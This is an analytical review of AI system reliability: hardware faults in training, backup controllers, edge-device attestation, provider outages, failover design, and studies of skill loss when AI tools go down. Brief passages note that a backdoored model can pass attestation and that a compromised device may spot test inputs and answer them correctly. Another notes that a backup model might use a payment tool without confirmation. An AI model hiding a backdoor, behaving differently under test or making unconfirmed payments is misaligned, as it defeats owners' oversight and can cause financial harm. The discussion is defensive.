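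Even many repetitions of a test can miss a hardware fault. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. If the true rate were 1 in 50, an engineer would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

As a last resort, ByteRobust reruns the actual training job on groups of machines, regrouping them between two rounds to identify the faulty machine. Suppose number 13 is faulty in a set of 24 machines numbered 0 to 23. The first round divides them into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The second round groups them by their remainder when divided by six, and the group with remainder 1 (machines 1, 7, 13 and 19) fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. The method works only if the fault appears in both rounds, and an intermittent fault may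 not.

Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, detects arithmetic faults without waiting for a visible failure. It gives two halves of the cluster identical data and compares hashes of their results at the boundaries between stages of the model. Healthy halves should match exactly, so a mismatch shows which stage contains the fault. Finding the stage can take hours. Training then resumes within an hour without the suspect machines, and engineers identify the exact chip offline. The system has handled 40 incidents at ByteDance.

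Lei and colleagues check the arithmetic during training. Most of the work consists of multiplying matrices, and a product *AB* can be checked with a column of ones, written **1**:

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

The left side adds up each row of the finished matrix product, and the right side computes the same sums with much less work. Rounding also makes the two sides differ slightly, which can hide a real error or cause a false alarm. Ma and colleagues found that a check of this kind was unreliable. Lei and colleagues compute the sums more precisely and treat a mismatch only as a possible error, which the software checks by repeating the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. The checks slowed training by 0.86%. After ByteDance introduced them, other methods found only one further incident. This is encouraging, but those other methods also miss faults.

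An owner can also undo the damage without looking for its source, which takes less work. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flag suspicious updates and recompute the latest training step. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. However, every fault that Lei and colleagues confirmed was permanent and recurred on the same GPU, so an owner who only recomputes would leave the faulty chip in place.

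### Checking a run after restart

Once a run has restarted, engineers can check the machines and the program by repeating work with a known result. After a planned code change, ByteDance sometimes restarts training several steps earlier than necessary and confirms that the new loss values match the old ones to the last bit. It can also have each machine run one training step of a small reference model on fixed data and compare the outputs.

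Neither check shows whether the checkpoint was already corrupted. If a faulty chip had altered the weights before the save, healthy machines would continue training from the altered weights. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault visibly affects the loss in 0.01% of steps, engineers will need about 10,000 steps to notice it, by which time ten or more checkpoints may contain the corruption.

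To find a known-good state, the owner could load an older checkpoint on trusted machines, repeat the training up to the next checkpoint and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. If they match exactly, the corruption did not change the weights during that stretch. The owner could continue until the first mismatch and restart from the checkpoint before it. This requires a record of the data used at each step and exactly repeatable training, which ByteDance achieved with no measurable loss of speed. It also assumes that the oldest checkpoint was sound, and repeating many stretches could take a lot of computing time.

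### Bit flips in deployed models

A model in use can also change if a bit of its stored weights flips because of radiation, worn hardware or a deliberate attack. The effect depends on which bit it is. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which eight bits set the scale of the number. As Xia and colleagues explain for training, flipping scale bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by

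$$2^{2^j}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \ldots, 7$$

provided the result is still a valid number. Flipping bit 3 makes a weight 256 times larger, and flipping bit 7 multiplies it by about 3 × 10³⁸. A flip from 1 to 0 divides by the same factor, which usually does less harm. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by less than 1%.

Error-correcting memory, which data centres commonly use, repairs most single-bit flips, but cheaper devices may lack it. Hashing the model file on disk won't reveal a flip in the copy in memory, so the owner has to hash that copy or reload the weights from a signed file. Reloading fully repairs a one-off flip, but a worn memory chip may flip the bit again.

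### Backup controllers for machines that cannot stop

Engineers can pause a training run to look for a fault, but a drone that shuts down its software in flight will crash. The *Simplex design* handles this with two controllers. An advanced controller, which may use machine learning, normally steers the machine. The second controller is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly or prove safe. A monitor switches to the second controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

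The timing of the switch is the difficult part. Suppose a delivery vehicle travels at speed *v*, its backup controller can brake at rate *a*, and switching takes a time *τ*. The monitor must switch while the distance to the nearest obstacle is still at least

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, needs 12 metres to stop. If the monitor switches to the backup controller when a stationary obstacle ahead is closer than that, the vehicle will hit it even if the backup works perfectly. The design also fails if the same fault or attack disables both controllers or the monitor, so it is safer to run the backup on separate hardware.

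A simple backup may keep a vehicle safe but not finish its journey. In *Chameleon*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) tried to preserve more of the vehicle's function after a memory corruption attack, in which an intruder exploits a programming error to overwrite part of a program's memory and take control. They divided the vehicle's software into 12 to 26 compartments, such as the one that updates its altitude, and trained a small neural network to imitate each one. When a monitor detects an attack, the matching network replaces the compromised compartment. The network does fixed arithmetic on a fixed number of inputs, so it is unlikely to contain the error that let the attacker in.

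The researchers used four simulated vehicles (two quadcopters, a rover and a plane that can take off vertically) and three real ones (a rover and two drones). For safety, they tested recovery from attacks only in simulation. They flew five missions and counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle ended less than 10 metres from its destination, a margin that allows for errors in satellite positioning. For comparison, they repeated the missions with no protection and with Gecko, an earlier system that replaces the compromised compartment with fixed default values. They forced the unprotected vehicles to land after a set time.

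| Response to the attack | Mean distance from destination | Range | Missions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (Chameleon) | 7.8 m | 5.1–9.6 m | 5 of 5 |
| Default values (Gecko) | 48.2 m | 29.2–69.3 m | 0 of 5 |
| None | 271 m | 26.9–380.3 m | 0 of 5 |

The advantage over default values is large, but after only five missions, all successful, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper bound). All five missions used the same kind of attack, and the worst result was only 0.4 metres inside the limit. Distance from the destination is also weak evidence of whether the vehicle would have hit something on the way. The comparison covers only Gecko's automatic mode, although Gecko also allows handwritten replacements, which are closer to a Simplex backup.

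On the real vehicles, Chameleon used 8.5% more processor time on average, and the software still met its deadlines. Salehi and Pattabiraman don't report how long the switch takes. The replacement has to be loaded from storage, and the delay could matter because a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in a tenth of a second.

False alarms do little harm. In ten simulated missions without an attack, replacing a healthy compartment left the vehicle 5.4 metres from its destination on average, and never more than 8.9 metres. A missed attack is much worse, because the replacement never takes over. Unlike a good Simplex backup, the replacement neural network is too complicated for anyone to verify its behaviour in every situation. It is better suited to finishing the current mission than to routine use, and the owner still has to fix the programming error afterwards.

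### Devices that cannot prove their integrity

Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the attacker never gets physical access to the vehicle. Owners of cameras, medical sensors and drones often can't assume this, because their devices run AI models far from any guarded data centre. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), by Oesch, Weber and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, examines how to protect and recover such devices. A central tool is *remote attestation*, in which a protected component measures the device's software and sends a signed report to a server. The server can withhold the model, or the key that decrypts it, from any device not in an approved state.

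Attestation describes the device at one moment, so it doesn't prove that the device used the approved model for a later decision. A model that already had a backdoor when the manufacturer approved it will also pass. Owners can also send test inputs with known answers, but a compromised device may detect them and return the correct answers. If a device fails these checks, the owner can revoke its credentials. This cuts the device off from future updates and keys but can't recover a model that someone has already copied.

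A device that is out of contact can't complete these checks, and Oesch and colleagues leave open what it should still be allowed to do. Stopping it isn't always safe, because quarantining a healthy drone or interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack. If devices shut down whenever they lost contact, an attacker could disable a whole fleet just by jamming its radio signals.

It makes more sense to decide this for each function than for the whole device. Let *p* be the probability that the device is compromised, *H* the harm if a compromised device performs the function, and *S* the harm if a healthy device stops performing it. Stopping the function does less expected harm when

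$$pH > (1-p)S, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{S}{S+H}$$

Accepting a new destination while offline might have a small benefit and a serious risk for a delivery drone. If *H* is 99 times *S*, the drone should lose this permission once *p* exceeds 1%. Landing at a site chosen in advance is different, because preventing a healthy drone from landing could cause a crash. By the same reasoning, a heart monitor should keep measuring and sounding alarms but might have to stop adjusting a patient's treatment.

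Permissions can also expire. If the chance of compromise rose by 0.1 percentage points for each day without contact, it would reach the drone's 1% limit after about ten days. Nobody knows this rate precisely, and it would jump if an attack had cut the connection. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) call for trials of jamming-resistant communications and for tests of civilian methods under hostile conditions.

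A compromised device may ignore any limit its own software is supposed to enforce. The limits therefore have to come from something the attacker doesn't control, such as keys that other systems stop accepting after a set date or, on a drone, a separate backup controller that can only land it. Oesch and colleagues also recommend giving each device its own credentials and limited authority, so that one captured device can't act on behalf of the others.

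When the device reconnects, its owner can repeat the attestation, reload a signed model and issue new credentials. Many secure devices refuse old versions, even correctly signed ones, because an attacker could use them to bring back a known flaw. To return such a device to an older model, the manufacturer would have to test that model again and release it under a new version number. Any data the device collected while offline would remain suspect, because attestation after reconnection can't show what software was running before.

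## Outage records of AI services and the value of a backup provider

A company that rents an AI model cannot repair it when the service fails, because the weights and the machines belong to the provider. The company can wait, hand the work to its staff, or send its requests to another provider. A second provider helps only if it is working at the time, so its value depends on how often each service fails and how often they fail together.

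### What goes wrong inside a provider

The most detailed records come from Microsoft, which hosts AI models for business customers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents there. Most began in the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model to answer requests. Typically the engine timed out on long requests or ran out of a resource such as memory. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers an earlier period and compares Microsoft's generative AI incidents with those in its other cloud services.

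| | Ranganathan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to June 2025 | June 2020 to February 2024 |
| Sample | 156 high-severity incidents | Hundreds of thousands for detection, an undisclosed number of severe ones for causes and fixes |
| Main causes | Inference engine 60%, infrastructure 20%, model settings 16% | Infrastructure 27%, configuration 25%, code bugs 22% |
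| Found by automatic monitoring | 74% | 62% |
| Cleared without a repair | 48% | 20% |
| Urgent code or settings change | 28% | Code fix 8%, configuration fix 13% |
| Rerouting traffic | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Repair time | A quarter took longer than about 32 hours in April and 49 hours in May | On average 1.7 times as long as for other cloud services |

A repair time of two days in the 2025 study does not necessarily mean that customers lost the service for that long. Repair time runs from the start of the problem until engineers have dealt with it, and an incident can raise the error rate without stopping every request. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the longest times to urgent code changes, which engineers have to validate before release. Chen and colleagues found that engineers often avoid such changes when they are in a hurry. Bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents in their sample,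 but code changes resolved only 7.6% and rollbacks resolved 15.2%.

Providers rarely resolved incidents by rerouting traffic, which is their own form of failover. This is surprising because 150 of the 156 incidents in the 2025 study affected a single *endpoint*, the address to which customers send requests for a particular model, and a healthy endpoint elsewhere could have been expected to take over. Ranganathan and colleagues describe spare GPU capacity as the limiting factor in recovering from machine failures, which partly explains why rerouting was rare. Many of the faults also cleared by themselves before anyone needed to reroute. In the one example that Ranganathan and colleagues plot, moving traffic to another endpoint raised the share of successful requests and shortened the incident.

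Their best-measured repair keeps connections open during long requests. For one customer, timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. They chose this customer as an illustration and had no comparison group, although they report similar improvements for other customers.

In the earlier study, 14.5% of the severe incidents involved answers that arrived normally but were bad. In some, a faulty GPU produced gibberish. In others, a content filter let harmful text through or blocked a legitimate request. Software that switches providers when it receives error messages would miss these incidents. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents before any monitor did, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other services. The monitors' false alarm rate was also higher for generative AI, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

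Chen and colleagues withhold the number of incidents and give repair times only in arbitrary units, so readers can compare AI services with other services but can't tell how many hours repairs took. Ranganathan and colleagues cover only incidents of severity 2 and 2.5, on a scale where 0 is the worst, so they exclude both the most damaging outages and the minor ones. All the data come from one company, and neither study tracks what customers did during outages.

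### Outages that came back

Public status pages show the failures that customers notice, and providers sometimes explain the cause. In 2026, OpenAI mostly attributed its failures to its own changes to settings and traffic. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 4 March a scheduling system ran a large batch of queued actions at once, which reduced model capacity for about 30 minutes. It attributes about two and a quarter hours of errors and delays on 2 June to a configuration rollout. On 14 July, a routing change crowded web traffic onto too few machines, and service recovered about 40 minutes later, after engineers reversed the change.

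Two other incidents that July are more instructive because the recovery from the first didn't last. On 25 July, a new configuration stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, so people couldn't log in. OpenAI rolled it back after 51 minutes. Engineers then tried to block the bad configuration, but the block failed because of a bug in the deployment system, and about an hour and a half later an automated deployment put the configuration back. The second outage lasted 34 minutes. Measuring only up to the first rollback would have made the recovery look quick and complete.

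The 23 July outage began at a company that supplies OpenAI's infrastructure. Its maintenance system extended routine work to the wrong equipment and removed the network routes into and out of one region. OpenAI says its engineers began moving traffic away from the region 65 minutes after the trouble started. The supplier had restored the routes by late morning, but its automatic defences against flooding attacks then started discarding traffic in other regions. Full recovery came almost seven hours after the outage began. OpenAI has since said it will rehearse losing a region and recovering afterwards.

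These accounts describe causes well but give little information about scale. The two July accounts refer to "some users" without giving the share of requests that failed, so an outsider can't calculate the service's availability from them. A status page may give the same space to an hour in which 2% of requests fail as to one in which all of them fail.

### What a second provider is worth

If two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and their failures are independent, both would be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. Failures with a shared cause can raise that figure sharply.

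Let *u* be the share of time each provider is down, and β the fraction of that downtime due to common-cause failures. The share of time both are down is then approximately

$$\beta u + \big((1-\beta)u\big)^2$$

The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is the chance that two unrelated failures overlap.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both providers down, per year |
|---|---|
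| None | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |

At 10%, the backup removes nine-tenths of the downtime, but the remaining downtime is about 20 times the figure calculated by assuming independent outages. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. Adding a third provider exposed to the same shared causes would cut downtime by only about 10 minutes a year, so a customer would do better to look for a second provider whose suppliers differ from the first's.

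The switch to the backup provider can also fail. If it fails one time in ten, the customer loses roughly another 4 hours a year even though a working provider is available.

In principle, a customer could estimate β as the share of one provider's downtime that coincides with the other's. If provider A was down for 44 hours last year and B was down during 5 of them, β is about 0.11. The estimate would be very rough, because one long shared outage could account for most of those 5 hours. It would also include overlaps not caused by shared equipment. For example, providers may run short of capacity at the same busy times of day, and a customer who needs the service then will find the backup less useful than the yearly average suggests.

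### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed. Anthropic makes Claude, and SpaceXAI, part of the rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collects the companies' explanations. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for the first two services. All times below are Pacific.

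| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 7:43 | Fix at 8:17, incident closed later | A routing error |

The three services' outages certainly overlapped, but the length of the overlap depends on what counts as being down. Ticong (2026), in the eWeek article *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three were affected at once for 93 minutes. That matches the time from 7:43 to 9:16, so it includes OpenAI's trouble after the 8:17 fix. Counting only the routing error would give 34 minutes. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status record, runs from 7:58 to 9:55, which would make the overlap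 78 minutes. Xinhua also mentions a later period of errors at OpenAI.

ChatGPT and Claude were not equally affected either. Pulsetic lists OpenAI's incident as minor, with a peak of 11 user reports an hour, while its *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists Claude's as major, with a peak of 185. User reports are a poor measure of how many requests failed, but the gap suggests that ChatGPT remained usable for many people.

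The incident lasted longer for some customers than the status pages indicate. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), the status record of Duke University's IT office, covers the OpenAI and Claude problems as one incident. The office confirmed OpenAI's recovery at 11:33, more than an hour and a half after the closing time in Pulsetic's copy. OpenAI also warned that some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their mobile devices again.

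No cloud company was the obvious common cause of the outages. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had reported no downtime that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally.

A link between Claude and Grok is plausible, though. Three months before the outage, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a data centre. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) noted that it was unclear which partners it meant. SpaceXAI's statement also didn't say whether the failed centre was Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents.

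The following week, 杨 wrote in a Chinese report, *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, that construction work had accidentally disrupted a power line to the Memphis centre, and that SpaceX had acknowledged knock-on effects for Anthropic and Google. The report's account of SpaceX's changes to its data centres draws on The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*. According to people familiar with SpaceX's first two centres, they opened with a fraction of the backup equipment that other large cloud companies install, so one broken component could stop a whole cluster. SpaceX's new managers want more backup power and cooling, and fuller tests before a centre opens.

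If that account is right, a firm that used Claude with Grok as its backup depended partly on the same power line for both. Anthropic has described the cause only as an infrastructure issue, so the cause remains unconfirmed. The evidence that Google was affected is weaker still. Users complained about Gemini, Google's model, that morning, but CircleID found no corresponding incident in Google's cloud records.

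OpenAI's overlapping incident is harder to explain. It may have been a coincidence, which is more likely than it seems. If a provider has one two-hour incident a week, the chance that it overlaps a given three-hour outage at another provider is about (3 + 2)/168, or 3%. The chance would be higher on a weekday morning if incidents cluster in working hours.

ITPro reports that some users of the social network X suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's problems began 80 minutes after Anthropic's. A service running at 70% of its capacity can take on about 43% more traffic before it is full, so a large enough migration could overload it. But OpenAI attributed its problems to a routing error, which can occur without extra traffic. Both could have contributed, since extra traffic makes a routing error more damaging.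 OpenAI hasn't released its traffic figures from 6:23 to 7:43, which would show whether there was a surge.

If the hypothesis is correct, backup plans can spread an outage. Customers who switch at the same time can overload the second provider, even though each customer's decision to switch is sensible. A customer can partly protect itself by reserving capacity with the backup provider and sending it only the most urgent work during an outage.

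### Switching to another provider's model

Suppose an insurer's claims assistant normally uses provider A and has provider B as a backup. The insurer runs a *gateway*, a program that receives each request and decides which provider gets it. The gateway might switch to B when more than 20% of requests to A in the last minute have failed. A lower threshold detects outages sooner but also responds to brief faults that would have cleared on their own, so the gateway usually retries a failed request after a short pause before switching. Because bad answers can arrive without an error message, the gateway should also send A a test claim with a known answer every few minutes.

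When the gateway switches providers, it stops sending work to A and sends new claims to B. The insurer needs an account with B, valid credentials and a high enough usage limit before the outage starts. B probably uses a different request format, so the gateway has to translate the instructions, the conversation and the descriptions of the tools the model may use. If A holds the only copy of the uploaded documents or earlier messages, B has to work without them. The insurer can avoid this by keeping its own copy.

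Ranganathan and colleagues describe long requests that timed out for the customer even though the server eventually completed them. If such a request included a payment and the gateway resent it to B, B might pay again unless the gateway gave it the same transaction identifier that it gave A.

When A recovers, the gateway should send it a few claims, check the results and then return the rest of the traffic gradually, because a sudden return could overload a service that has only just restarted. It is simplest to let B finish the claims it has begun, since A has no record of B's work on them.

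Even if every step works, B is a different model. The insurer may have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit A, and B may interpret "flag anything unusual" much more broadly. If B accepts less text than A, the software may cut off the end of a long claim file, which could be where the doctor's report is. B may also be more likely to use the payment tool without confirmation, so the payment system itself should enforce spending limits, whichever model makes the request. B's content filter might block a graphic description of an injury that A would have processed, or allow something that A would have blocked.

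The outage studies do not measure these differences. Ranganathan and colleagues calculate the share of valid requests that succeed, but a successful request can still return a wrong decision. Overall accuracy is also not enough to compare two models. Suppose A and B each decide 480 of 500 old claims correctly. Both score 96%, but if they fail on entirely different claims, 40 customers (8%) would get a different result depending on which model was working. The insurer should compare the decisions claim by claim and focus on costly errors, such as improper payments. If B makes no improper payments in 500 representative tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its improper payment rate is still about 0.6%.

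Small incompatibilities add up when the assistant works in many steps. If B formats each tool request correctly 98% of the time and a claim needs 20 requests, about two-thirds of claims will go through without a formatting error.

Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that employees can complete the same task with the fallback, without requesting new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. This tests much more than sending B a message to see whether it replies. It would still miss differences that employees don't notice, so it should accompany the claim-by-claim comparison.

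The insurer could avoid many of these differences by renting the same model from a second host. The instructions would need few changes, but the hosts' filters and settings might still differ, and a flaw in the model would affect both. A smaller open-weight model on the insurer's own machines would keep running if any outside provider failed, but it would probably handle fewer claims well, leaving clerks to decide the rest.

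### When the backup adds a failure of its own

Every request now passes through the gateway, so the assistant stops if the gateway does. A gateway that is down 0.1% of the time adds almost 9 hours of outage a year. With two providers that share a tenth of their downtime, this raises the yearly downtime from 4.6 hours to about 13, still much less than the 44 hours with a single provider. But for a provider that is down only 0.05% of the time, or 4.4 hours a year, the same gateway would cause more downtime than it could prevent.

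A backup can also interfere with the system it is meant to protect. On 13 November 2026, an outage at Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, affected more than 10,000 companies. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) attributes it to an unintended connection between Workday's production databases and its disaster-recovery environment, the standby systems kept for emergencies. Kerravala doesn't explain how the connection caused the outage. In general, standby systems need recent data from the live ones, and a misconfigured link meant to carry data one way may carry commands or faults the other way. Letting the standby system read live data but not change it would remove part of this risk.

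The day before, a failure of Microsoft 365 had lasted nearly 24 hours and affected users in 74 countries and territories. Kerravala reports that a bug had been in Microsoft's network gateway servers since July, and that the failure spread worldwide when safeguards meant to contain regional problems didn't work. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, went down along with Outlook and Teams. An office that had planned to replace Copilot with people working by email and video call would have lost those tools at the same time. A human fallback needs a telephone list and copies of the essential files that don't depend on the same account.

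## What happens to people and firms that lose an AI tool

When an AI claims assistant fails, clerks can take over only if they still know how to decide claims without it. Continuity plans often assume they do. Some researchers have tested this assumption by studying professionals who worked without an AI tool after getting used to it. Others have compared people's output during an outage or a ban with their output at other times.

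### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of endoscopists' skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

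| Examinations | Adenoma found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists came to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

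But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may inspect less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The study also had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI.

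Chance may also explain part of the fall. The rate at the centre that started highest dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, and an unusually high rate tends to fall back even if nothing changes. Without that centre, the overall fall is only 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for patients, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

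Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's own title, accept the finding but dispute its interpretation. They argue that people naturally practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and that this becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that the damage could be greater for serrated polyps, which are harder to see and are not counted in the detection rate. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis, and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

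A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. It counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
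|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. This doesn't rule out a moderate loss, since the experienced group's confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. In the inexperienced group, ordinary learning over almost a year and a half could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of that group's seven members also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

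The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. The Polish drop could also have been mostly in small adenomas, which the Norwegian measure ignores. The Polish conditions are closer to a one-day outage, in which the tool disappears in the middle of regular use.

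Evidence from other work is mixed. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors cite research showing that heavy automation weakened airline pilots' manual flying. But Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. The agents may have learned good answers from the assistant, while software that points out a growth may teach an endoscopist little about how to search for one.

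### Programmers during Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority moved to block ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned about four weeks later. The ban created a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researchers' control that takes something away from one group but not from a similar one. To estimate its effect, researchers subtract the change elsewhere from the change in Italy:

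$$\text{effect} = (\text{Italy}_{\text{during}} - \text{Italy}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{others}_{\text{during}} - \text{others}_{\text{before}})$$

This removes the influence of anything that affected all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

Estimates vary widely, even from the same researchers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. It used the public activity of more than 8,000 professional users on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A year later, the researchers replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before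 and after the ban. The newer paper finds no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output, though Italian users became about a third less likely to close issues (reported bugs and requests).

In the later analysis, the ban made less experienced programmers more productive. On an average day, about 23% of them did some recorded work, and the ban raised this by about 2 percentage points. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on faulty code from ChatGPT, or that ChatGPT had distracted them.

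Four days may be too short to see the full effect on software projects. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced a combined count of new projects, code changes and proposed changes by 6.4%, and reduced programmers' use of languages new to them by 8.4%. Contrary to the four-day study, they found that novices gained the most output from having access. The two studies used different periods, countries and measures of output, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

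All of these figures are averages that include people who never used ChatGPT. If a share *s* of programmers relied on it and the others were unaffected, then

$$\text{average loss} = s \times \text{loss per user}$$

With *s* at 30%, an average loss of 6.4% would mean that each user lost about 21%. People who got round the ban also dilute the estimate. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, also remained available. The estimate therefore reflects the loss of one tool when programmers had substitutes and had used ChatGPT for only four months.

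Investors seem to have expected some harm to businesses. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian firms with greater exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. Share prices reflect what investors feared, including further restrictions, so the figure doesn't measure lost production. Financial analysts in Italy also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian firm, which is a more direct sign of dependence.

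### Trading during outages

Outages let researchers compare many short interruptions instead of one long ban. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied share trading during ChatGPT outages in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower than average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng is a professor. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), the effect was stronger for companies with news just before or during the outage, when traders have the most to read. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) reports a similar fall of 5.6% in trading by private investors, measured in five-minute intervals.

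A fall in trading shows that some investors depended on ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that they were worse off. Some may have delayed a trade by an hour, and others may have avoided a bad one.

Wu's study is much more recent and separates people who use AI to build software from the software they have already built. It covers automated cryptocurrency trading programs from January 2025 to October 2026, such as those that exploit price differences between exchanges. Public blockchains record each new program's release and its later trades. Wu matched these records with outages at Anthropic and OpenAI and estimated how an eight-hour outage changed the number of operators releasing new trading programs.

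| Day | Releases compared with the usual rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

Wu interprets the pattern as delayed work, with an outage holding up both programs that are almost ready and those that would have been ready two days later. The rebound on the third day is too uncertain to confirm this, and total releases over the four days were still about 15% below normal. In the model, each extra hour of outage reduces releases by the same percentage. The ratio of 0.67 for an eight-hour outage implies a reduction of about 5% an hour, so a four-hour outage would give a ratio of about 0.82.

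Programs already in use kept trading during outages. The most common type of trade ran at 0.99 of its usual rate (0.96 to 1.02), probably because these programs have to act within milliseconds and can't wait seconds for a language model. Releases of all kinds of software by the same operators didn't fall significantly, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did fall sharply, and Wu leaves the cause unresolved. The blockchain doesn't record which operators used AI or switched to another provider, so the dependence is inferred from timing.

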